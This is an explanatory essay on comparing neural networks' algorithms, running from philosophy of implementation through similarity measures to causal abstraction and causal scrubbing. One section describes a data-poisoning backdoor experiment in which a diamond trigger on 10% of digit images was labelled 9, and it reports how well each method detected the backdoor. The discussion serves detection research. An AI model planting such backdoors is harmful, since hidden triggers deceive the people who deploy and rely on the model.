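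In these tests, evidence of an intermediate step shows that an operation isn't basic, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has thought of the right experiment. Pylyshyn said that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for an operation to be basic, and that response times and cognitive impenetrability might not pick out the same set of operations.

Response times can also fit more than one algorithm. Dawson (2022), in *Cognitive Architectures*, gives the example of Saul Sternberg's memory experiments. People took steadily longer to check whether an item was on a memorised list as the list got longer. Checking the items one at a time would produce this result, but so would checking them all at once, if each check slowed down as the list grew.

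Choosing the basic operations is therefore the weak point of strong equivalence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon faced this problem in their work on human problem-solving, which Pylyshyn quotes. If the operations are too large, the real problem-solving may happen inside one of them, where the theory doesn't explain it. If they are too small, each step looks arbitrary because the description has broken up the larger plan that explains it.

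Researchers who study neural networks can read and change every activation directly, so unlike psychologists, they don't have to infer intermediate values from what someone reports. Timing is less useful to them, since a simple feedforward network runs through the same layers whatever the input. They also still have to choose the basic operations. The multiplications and additions are known exactly, but they are too small in the way Newell and Simon described. Researchers could instead choose hidden units, attention heads or directions in a layer's activations, and two networks can be strongly equivalent under one choice but not another.

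### Several levels inside Marr's middle one

The same difficulty affects Marr's middle level, representation and algorithm. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of computation. Stochastic gradient descent trains networks by making many small adjustments, each based on a sample of the data. Adam is a version of it with a particular rule for the size of the adjustments. Anyone writing a program for Adam must also choose further details, such as the overall learning rate. Two programs can both use stochastic gradient descent while only one uses Adam, or both use Adam with different learning rates. All these descriptions belong to the middle level, so "the same at Marr's algorithmic level" could mean several things.

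Pylyshyn's functional architecture divides the algorithmic level in another way. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* places the architecture within that level because the architecture supplies the operations from which algorithms are made, but notes that researchers need separate evidence that any given operation is basic. A basic operation in one description may be a whole algorithm in a finer one, as with taking a remainder in Euclid's algorithm. Marr's scheme places the algorithm between the function and the hardware, but doesn't specify how detailed its description should be.

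### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

So far the arguments have assumed that, once we choose a level, a system either implements an algorithm or doesn't. In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of the computational view of mind that he had helped to found, argued that this is an empty distinction. He claimed that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction, which works for a rock as follows:

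1. Take the rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam argued that this is true of ordinary objects because radiation from outside keeps affecting them.
3. Let s1 be the set of all the physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. By the assumption in step 2, these sets don't overlap.
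4. Choose an automaton, for example one that alternates between states A and B. Over seven steps it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
5. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state *b* whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6. Pair *a* with A and *b* with B.

The rock now goes from *a* to *b* and back as the automaton goes from A to B and back. The same procedure works for any automaton without inputs, because we can always define the rock's states after the fact to fit the automaton's sequence. The philosopher John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. He suggested that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar.

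Putnam made a weaker claim about machines with inputs and outputs, since we can't relabel those as freely as internal states. He argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If he were right, weak equivalence would guarantee strong equivalence. Any two networks with the same input-output behaviour would run all the same algorithms, and we wouldn't need to examine their internals to compare them.

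### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the rock only happens to go through the right sequence of states. To implement an automaton, a system must be such that *if* it were in a state paired with A, it *would* go to one paired with B. Had the weather been slightly different, the rock might have gone into a state outside the list. Many automata also have states that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's construction, which matches only one run, doesn't determine what the rock would do in those. Another natural objection is that *a* and *b* are artificial states, since each is just a list of unrelated conditions, but Chalmers doesn't rely on it because he doubts that there is an objective test for which states are natural.

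Chalmers then shows that a modest addition to the object, a clock and a dial, meets this objection. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays in whatever position it is put. Each position of the dial gives another full sequence of clock states, which we can pair with automaton states that the actual run missed. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because without inputs each state can lead to only one next state.

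Inputs allow the sequence to branch, so a clock that ignores them no longer works. Chalmers gets around this by adding an input memory, which enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. No two histories then share a physical state, so we can pair each history with whatever state the automaton would have reached after it. In his example, one machine always outputs 0, while another does a long calculation to determine whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and an input memory, the first machine implements the second, a result Chalmers calls "quite counterintuitive".

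He solves this by requiring structure within each state. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, each with its own rule for how its next value depends on the current values and inputs. A physical system implements such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of component values, including those that never occur in normal operation. Interchange interventions on a network create combinations like these by placing a value computed from one input among values computed from another.

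Giving each component a separate input memory does not meet this requirement, because each memory records only its own past, while the automaton's rules usually make a component depend on the others. Copying every component's record into every other component at each step would fix this, but with three components the records would triple in length each time. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times their original length.

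### How far the reply succeeds

Chalmers's reply works against the rock and the wall, because no object of realistic size meets his conditions for a complicated automaton by accident. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers with a weaker result, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This may matter for consciousness, if what a system *would* have done can't affect what it experiences now, but it matters much less for comparing algorithms, because an algorithm is supposed to cover untried inputs.

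The reply doesn't give each system a single algorithm, and Chalmers accepts this. He agrees that a brain or a computer implements many automata at different levels of detail, and that which one we use to describe it depends on our purposes. The philosopher Shagrir argues that, under Chalmers's theory and others, a single system could even implement several different complex automata at once. Two networks that share one algorithm may therefore also implement others that they don't share.

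Chalmers identifies two flaws in his conditions. They still admit the extremely large systems with tripling records, which he thinks a better definition should exclude, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition. They may also be too strict, because computers often move a value around in memory instead of keeping it in a fixed region. But if we drop the requirement of separate regions, each component can be an arbitrary function of the whole system's state. Any system that implements the corresponding automaton without components then also implements the one with components, so the extra structure no longer excludes anything.

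The requirement of separate regions is a serious problem for trained networks, which usually spread each quantity over many units that also carry other quantities. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. Researchers couldn't find separate groups of hidden units that played the roles of B1 and B2, but they found both variables after rotating the space of the layer's activations so that each new axis was a mixture of units. This network doesn't implement the staged circuit under Chalmers's strict definition, but it does if rotations are allowed.

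The direct circuit shows why it is hard to decide how much more to allow. It has no component for whether the second pair matches, but we can always work this out by checking whether D1 equals D2. If we count that comparison as a variable, the direct circuit contains everything in the staged one. To make it behave as though the first pair matched, we set D1 to 1 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that looks only at the second pair. Geiger and colleagues show that operations of this kind can reproduce every intervention on the staged circuit. The last row of the table then changes from "different" to "same", although neither circuit has changed. A recent theorem extends this kind of result to almost any network and any algorithm for its task, provided there is no limit on the mapping.

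Geiger and colleagues accept that all of these cases are implementation in a minimal sense, but they argue that not all of them are explanatory. On their view, an algorithm explains a network's behaviour when it helps to predict what the network will do with new inputs. A child who had learned the staged procedure with shapes and faces should also manage it with arrows pointing up and down, since only the objects have changed. This view gives some reason to prefer simple mappings such as rotations, because variables that the network can easily use are more likely to play the same role on new inputs. But simple mappings can miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that stored the symbols in a form no linear mapping captures.

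## Measuring outputs, weights and activations

Researchers need a candidate algorithm before they can look for variables such as B1 and B2 inside a network. Without one, they can still compare two networks' outputs, weights or hidden activations directly.

### Agreement on some inputs and on all inputs

The simplest comparison is to run both networks on the same inputs and check whether the outputs match. Networks that agree on those inputs can still differ on others, as Networks 1 and 2 do at (0.5, 0.5). For an image classifier, even a large test set covers a tiny fraction of the possible images. Someone who tampers with the training data can exploit this by planting a backdoor, a special response to a trigger that never occurs in ordinary images.

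For some networks, researchers can use the weights alone to establish agreement on every input. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a polynomial-time procedure that decides whether two sets of weights compute the same function. It covers a restricted class of ReLU networks with two hidden layers and assumes the weights contain no special coincidences. A positive result establishes only what Pylyshyn called weak equivalence.

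### Different weights, same function

Comparing weights number by number is too strict, because many changes to the weights, such as reordering or rescaling the hidden units, have no effect on the function. In Network 1, for example, we can double h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1) by replacing it with ReLU(2a + 2b − 2), and halve its outgoing weight from −2 to −1. The output stays the same for every input because ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x). Any positive factor works in place of 2, so each network belongs to an infinite family of networks that compute the same function.

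If these were the only such changes, we could compare functions by comparing weights up to reordering and rescaling. For networks with one hidden layer, this is nearly true. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that the function fixes the weights up to reordering and rescaling for a dense set of weight settings, which means that an arbitrarily small nudge can bring any network into the set. He also gave an exception:

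- *f*(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6
- *g*(x, y) = ReLU(2 − x − y) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

*f* and *g* are equal for all x and y. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, reversing the sign inside a unit changes the output by a linear term. The three linear terms add up to a constant, which the difference between the final constants, −6 and −10, cancels. Each hidden unit of *g* is active exactly where its counterpart in *f* is inactive, except at the boundary, where both are zero. No reordering or positive rescaling of the hidden units turns one network into the other.

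In deeper networks, the weights can vary in more ways without changing the function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. They also constructed regions where the weights can vary continuously in other ways without changing the function, even though no unit can be removed. Their theorem doesn't show which kind of region training leads to.

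Networks of different depth can compute the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Both sides clip x to the range from 0 to 1, but the left side needs two hidden layers and the right side only one. They translated networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1, and considered inputs in the same range. They proved that two ReLU networks, apart from some degenerate ones, compute the same function on these inputs exactly when one network's formula can be turned into the other's by applying the logic's axioms finitely many times.

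Yanofsky also defined sameness by chains of rewrites, but chose rewrites that seemed to leave a program essentially unchanged. Zhang and Bölcskei's rewrites are complete, so they can turn any network into any other that computes the same function. If all of these rewrites counted as preserving the algorithm, any two networks that compute the same function would implement the same algorithm.

### Comparing hidden activations

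Two popular measures compare activations without matching individual units. Let X be a table of one network's hidden activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the other network. The product XXᵀ is the representational similarity matrix. Its entry for two inputs is the dot product of their activations, which is large when the activations are strong and point in similar directions. The entry for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) is 0 in Network 2, but in Network 1 it is 1, as high as the entry for either input with itself.

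Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries of the two matrices:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation(XXᵀ, YYᵀ)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts each unit's average activation. In its usual linear form, which *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) sets out, it is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

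where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if we rotate the activations or multiply them all by one factor. CKA became popular partly because it could recognise corresponding layers in networks that differed only in seed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that several earlier measures had failed to do this.

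On the four Boolean inputs, the CKA between Networks 1 and 2 is about 0.04. This low value seems right for two networks with different steps, but we can raise it above 0.999 without changing either network's output for any input. To do this, we give each network an extra hidden unit, ReLU(10a), with an outgoing weight of zero, and its large activations dominate both tables. Rescaling can instead make the CKA too low. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of h2 in Network 1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the CKA between the original and the altered copy is 0.82, although they compute the same function in the same way.

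### When activations and functions come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the weights of a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x, can vary without changing that output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output. They found weights that perfectly solved a task about the positions of items in a hierarchy while the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a different function with identical hidden activations.

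They then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, and altered it until its activations for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted label for every training image stayed the same, although the exact outputs did not. Other changes that preserved the outputs exactly could also remove the task's structure from the similarity matrix.

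RSA does track function in some of these linear networks. When the weights are as small as possible, the training data determine the similarity matrix uniquely. The same is true when the hidden activations and output weights are minimised together, but the matrix is different, so RSA can show a mismatch between two minimal solutions to the same task. Braun and colleagues showed that robustness to random noise in the weights favours minimal solutions, while good performance on new data does not.

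Similarity scores can also mislead for recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves over time. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalising similar activity. They point out that a network could push its RSA and CKA scores arbitrarily close to 0 by running a version of the reference solution in some directions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity. To prevent this, they penalised how well a linear map could predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. One task was to keep a running total of whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. All 40 ordinarily trained networks stored the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states, but the penalised networks used oscillations.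 The evidence for a different method came from analysing how the activity evolved, since a low similarity score could have arisen without one.

Large-scale comparisons have not identified one best measure. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) surveys tests in which CKA scores stayed high even after researchers removed so much of a representation that accuracy fell by over 15 percent. In other tests, researchers set CKA scores to chosen values with almost no effect on the networks' outputs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports a benchmark with 14 network designs, 10 seeds and 7 datasets, which checks whether similarity scores track differences in the networks' outputs. How well a measure did depended heavily on the task.

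Another approach, model stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connector. The two networks are considered compatible if the combined network performs well. But Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and even did the same with clustered random noise. To classify digits, the later layers need only inputs that fall into suitable groups, regardless of what produced the groups. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to the fact that stitching does not test which differences between inputs each model ignores.

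*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task that depends on the input, a result that seems to favour activation measures. It is compatible with the result of Braun and colleagues, because it concerns what could be read out of the activations, whereas theirs concerns what the network's own output weights do read out.

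Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure hardly matters for minimal networks on hard tasks. Their theorem assumes that a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations exactly into the other's at two successive layers. If the first of these layers has *d* units, and no network of the same design can solve the task with fewer than *m* useful units in that layer, then at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's units have individual counterparts in the other network. When a task needs 90 units and the layer has 100, at least 90% match. With 1,000 units the guarantee falls to 9%, so the theorem is informative only about networks with little spare capacity.

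The amount of error we allow also matters. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that assign a probability to each possible answer by comparing a vector for the input with a vector for each answer, as language models do with the next word. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors vary enough to span the whole space, their input vectors are related by an invertible linear map. If the probabilities are only nearly the same, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the input vectors need not be related in this way. Nielsen and colleagues showed this by rearranging the clusters of input vectors together with their answer vectors, so that each input still pointed towards the right answer but had different neighbours. They could then bring the divergence arbitrarily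 close to zero by lengthening the answer vectors, without changing the input vectors. They found a similar effect in trained image classifiers that performed about equally well.

### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, set three requirements for a better measure. It should depend on the model rather than on a sample of data, so that it can detect behaviour outside the sample. It should stay the same when the weights change but the function does not. It should be practical to compute for large networks. They changed the network because they think no measure can meet all three requirements for ordinary networks.

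In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs instead of applying ReLU to one. The layer computes D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)), where L, R and D are weight matrices, x includes a constant 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each output is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, and stacking layers gives polynomials of higher degree.

Two small bilinear networks illustrate the comparison. The first has one hidden unit, (a − b)·(a − b), which is also its output. The second has hidden units h1 = (a + b)·(a + b) and h2 = a·b, and outputs h1 − 4·h2. Both compute a² − 2ab + b², which is the exclusive or of a and b when each is 0 or 1. The table shows each network's weight on each product, with the factor from L first and the factor from R second.

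| Network | a·a | a·b | b·a | b·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second, symmetrised | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The cosine between the first two rows is only 0.58, because the second network splits the total weight of −2 on *ab* unevenly between a·b and b·a. That split can't affect the output, so tensor similarity removes it by averaging the two entries, a step called symmetrisation. If A and B are the symmetrised tables of weights (tensors) and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, then

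similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

which is now 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues mostly use a weighted version, in which ⟨A, B⟩ equals the average product of the two networks' outputs on random inputs from a normal distribution. They compute this average exactly from the weights, without drawing any inputs. Under this version, the polynomial a + b − 2ab, which also gives exclusive or on the four Boolean inputs, scores 0.47 against (a − b)².

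In either version, a score of 1 guarantees that one function is a positive multiple of the other. Multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by 3 leaves the score at 1, even though it makes the classifier more confident in the same answers.

For a single layer the converse also holds, so proportional functions always score 1. In deeper networks the full table is too large to build or symmetrise, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise one layer at a time. This fails to detect some cases where two networks compute the same function. For example, one two-layer network might square *a* and *b* and then multiply the results, while another multiplies *a* by *b* and then squares the product. Both compute a²b², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a score of 0.

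### What tensor similarity detected

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tested whether tensor similarity could detect forgetting. They trained a one-layer bilinear network on photographs of house-number digits, starting with 0 to 4 and adding one digit at a time. They then trained it without the 9s, which made it forget them, and then put the 9s back. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without. When they restricted the calculation to the weights behind the output for 9, the stage after forgetting resembled the stages before the network had seen a 9. CKA on the outputs and a direct comparison of weights showed the change much less clearly. They found the same pattern when they compared the network with the weight change that learning 9 had caused in a second network with a different seed, so the measure isn't limited to a single training run.

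In the second experiment, a one-layer network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 60% of them. It soon answered the training pairs correctly, and later jumped from chance to perfect accuracy on the rest. Similarities between copies saved during training formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on the held-out pairs reached 100%, so equally accurate copies still differed as functions over the wider range of inputs.

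The backdoor experiment tested behaviour outside the usual data. The researchers stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images of digits and labelled those images 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how sharply each method separated the copies saved before the attack from those saved after it, by subtracting the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them.

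| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond trigger worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity can be used without knowing the trigger, but it requires an earlier, clean copy of the network.

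The last experiment used a language model with two bilinear attention layers and about 2.9 million parameters. The researchers compared 101 copies of the model, saved as it trained on about 3.9 billion word fragments. Other measures separated only the earliest copies from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct phases. Unlike the digit and backdoor experiments, this one had no known change to check the results against, so it is weaker evidence that tensor similarity found something real.

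Tensor similarity needs no data, but a score below 1 still depends on the choice of normally distributed inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this choice by training small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawn from nine distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of outputs on the actual inputs was above 0.9 for eight distributions but only 0.61 for the ninth, where the last number was always −10 and many of the weights therefore had little effect on the answer. A larger limitation is that the method doesn't apply to most leading models, which use other non-linear functions.

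Two networks can both get a perfect score and still compute their outputs in different steps. The two bilinear networks for a² − 2ab + b² both score 1, but the first squares the difference of its inputs, while the second squares their sum and subtracts a correction when both inputs are 1. Setting h2 to zero in the second network removes the correction, so its output is 4 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1, and its other three answers stay correct. Setting the first network's only hidden unit to zero makes its output 0 for every input.

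## Testing whether two networks share a high-level causal model

To identify the steps a network takes, researchers write down a candidate algorithm, change values inside the network, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Setting a hidden unit to zero doesn't identify these steps, though it can show that two networks work differently. If two networks both pass the test for the same algorithm, we have some reason to think that both run it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the test to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) set out a general theory.

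### Causal models and alignment maps

A deterministic causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. We supply the values of the input variables ourselves. A trained network is a causal model with a variable for every input, activation and output. A candidate algorithm is a much smaller one. For the formula "*a* or *b*, and not both", the model, which we can call H, has two inputs and three computed variables:

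- O = *a* or *b*
- A = *a* and *b*
- Z = O and not A, which is the answer

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its mechanism, and the variables that depend on it then update as usual. If *a* and *b* are both 0, setting O to 1 changes Z from 0 to 1.

To compare a network L with H, we need an alignment map. It assigns each variable of H its own group of network variables, such as a few hidden units, and ignores the rest. The groups can't overlap. The map also translates the values in each group into a value of the corresponding variable in H. Together, these translations give a function τ from complete states of the network to complete states of H, and a function ω from interventions on the network to interventions on H. ω is undefined for interventions that have no counterpart in H, which may include changing only half of a group.

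H is a constructive abstraction of L under this map if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Solve(L*ᵢ*)) = Solve(H*ω(i)*)

where L*ᵢ* is the network with intervention *i* in place, and Solve gives the values that all of a model's variables take. The left side means that we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The right side means that we translate the intervention first and then run H. The two routes must always lead to the same state, which mathematicians express by saying that the diagram of the two routes commutes.

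Researchers usually test this condition with interchange interventions. They run the network on a "base" input but replace a group's values with the values it takes on a "source" input. They then make the same swap in H and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

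With this procedure, nobody has to work out in advance how the network encodes each variable. A group's values on an input stand for the value of the corresponding variable in H on that input. This translation fails only if two inputs produce the same values in the group but different values of the variable in H.

### The test on Networks 1 and 2

Network 1 has hidden units h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), and its output is h1 − 2·h2. We can pair h1 with O and h2 with A, and count any output above 0.5 as 1. The four possible inputs give 96 interchange interventions: 16 that change h1, 16 that change h2, and 64 that change both using separate sources. The output depends only on the two hidden values, so we need to check only six cases.

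| h1 | h2 | Network 1: output | Network 1: answer | O | A | H: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answers agree in every case, so the IIA is 100%. Three of the six cases never occur when the network runs normally, and only these need the threshold, because their outputs are 2, −2 and −1. The alignment map also assigns h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 to the same value of O. At this level of description, Network 1 runs the "or, and not both" algorithm.

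Network 2, with h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(b − a), cannot implement H. Its hidden values are both 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but O and A are both 0 for the first input and both 1 for the second. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and we replace its value of O with the source's. H outputs 1 if the source is (1, 1) and 0 if the source is (0, 0). In Network 2, the two sources supply identical hidden values, so the output is the same for both and must be wrong for one of them. This is true for any choice of units and any rotation of the hidden layer.

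Network 2 fits the model for "*a* and not *b*, or *b* and not *a*", but Network 1 doesn't, because its hidden values are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the model requires them to differ. The causal test therefore distinguishes the two networks and gives an algorithm for each.

Perfect IIA is slightly weaker than constructive abstraction because it compares only outputs. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research forum, Erik and co-authors give the extreme case of a network whose output never changes. A high-level model with the same constant output gets perfect IIA no matter how many steps it includes that the network doesn't perform. Perfect IIA does guarantee abstraction when the high-level model has only one intermediate variable.

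The post also shows why tests should change several variables at once. If a network does the same calculation many times and uses the majority result, changing one copy has no effect, so a causal model that assigns the copies quite different roles can pass every test that changes only one variable.

### Learning the alignment map

The units of Network 1 happen to correspond to the variables of H, but in most trained networks each variable is spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small network that computes "*a* and *b*". Its hidden units are roughly 0.94*a* − 0.34*b* and 0.34*a* + 0.94*b*, and it outputs 1 when their sum exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

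Suppose we pair the first unit with *a* and the second with *b*. We run the network on (0, 1) and give the first unit its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. The causal model predicts 1, since both of its variables are now 1. But the second unit is still 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs 0. This happens because each unit mixes the two inputs. The network's weights rotate the point (a, b) by 20 degrees, so if we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly *a* and *b*. If we swap the first of these coordinates instead and then undo our rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network gives the right answer. All the other interchange interventions also succeed.

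Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation instead of relying on someone to spot it:

1. Choose a layer, and choose how many of its rotated dimensions to give each variable of H.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of hidden activations with a matrix R, which starts out arbitrary.
3. Replace the chosen dimensions of the base with those of the source, undo the rotation, and let the network finish its calculation.
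4. Compare the result with the answer H gives after the same swap, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, without changing the network's own weights.

For one variable, the new hidden state is

h_new = R⁻¹((I − D)·R·h_base + D·R·h_source)

where D keeps the dimensions that belong to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and I is the identity matrix.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

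Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a task from psychology in which two pairs of objects must either both match or both not match. They represented each object by a list of random numbers and trained a network with three ReLU layers, which was perfectly accurate even on objects it had not seen in training. They then tested three causal models of the network, all of which solve the task. The first computes whether each pair matches, the second computes this only for the first pair, and the third stores the identity of the first object and makes every comparison in the final step.

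The table gives the best IIA in the network's first hidden layer for each model. Guessing would give about 0.50. For comparison, the researchers also searched groups of neighbouring units without rotation and tested the assignment of whole units closest to the learned rotation.

| High-level model | Learned rotation | Search over groups of units | Closest assignment of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
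| First pair's relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A search restricted to whole units would have wrongly rejected the algorithm, because its best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for both relations fell to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. The figures were measured on the interventions used to learn the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts on a single network. They show that distributed alignment search (DAS) can find structure that earlier methods missed, but not how often networks trained on this task learn that structure.

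The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, whose accuracy was at chance. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer gives the search more patterns to exploit. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide layer.

Even a perfect score may not show what a network has stored. In a second experiment, BERT, a language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". BERT aligned perfectly with a causal model that has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation. But the dimensions for entailment split almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 0.98, into one part for the identity of each word. BERT still stored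 both words' identities at this point, which is enough to work out the relation later. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.51, so that network had already computed the relation and no longer stored the first object's identity there.

### Matching graphs node by node

Comparing computational graphs directly can match networks that implement different algorithms if the graphs record only wiring, as Networks 1 and 2 showed, though it seems simpler than finding a high-level model. This test pairs each node of one network with a node of the other so that connected nodes are always paired with connected nodes.

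Requiring a pairing of all the nodes can also be too strict. Suppose we replace h1 in Network 1 with two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight. The new network has three hidden units instead of two, so its nodes can't all be paired with the original's, although little about the method has changed. An alignment map can put both copies in the group for O, and the network still passes the test for H.

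Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment map combines three operations: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values, as when h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 both become O = 1. Unlike node-by-node matching, which permits none of these, causal abstraction permits all three but requires the resulting model to predict the effects of interventions.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a related test that intervenes only on the network. A hypothesis pairs each node of H with a node of the network. Working backwards from the output, the procedure replaces each paired activation with its value on another randomly chosen input that gives the H node the same value. It replaces unpaired activations with their values on any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

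For example, when Network 1 has input (0, 1), we can replace h1 with its value for (1, 1), since O is 1 for both inputs, and h2 with its value for (0, 0), since A is 0 for both. The output is then 2, which still counts as 1. If we pair the units of Network 2 with O and A in the same way, these replacements set both hidden values to 0, and the answer is wrong.

Redwood tested its explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets balance. Each version of the explanation was scored by how much of the network's performance it preserved, where 100% is the untouched network's performance and 0% is its performance against randomly shuffled labels. Two partial versions scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. Redwood also studied how a two-layer language model does induction, which means predicting that a word will be followed by the same word as it was earlier in the text.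 The usual simple explanation of induction scored only 35%, and a more complicated one scored 86%.

Causal scrubbing accepts some hypotheses that interchange interventions reject. Erik and co-authors describe a model that has one node for each node of the network, and each model node stores everything it receives. This model treats every detail as important, so scrubbing makes no replacements that could expose an error, and the hypothesis passes. Any two networks with the same wiring would share this model. Scrubbing is stricter in another respect. It treats each path from input to output as having its own copy of every component on the path, so it can mix activations from more inputs than ordinary interchange interventions can.

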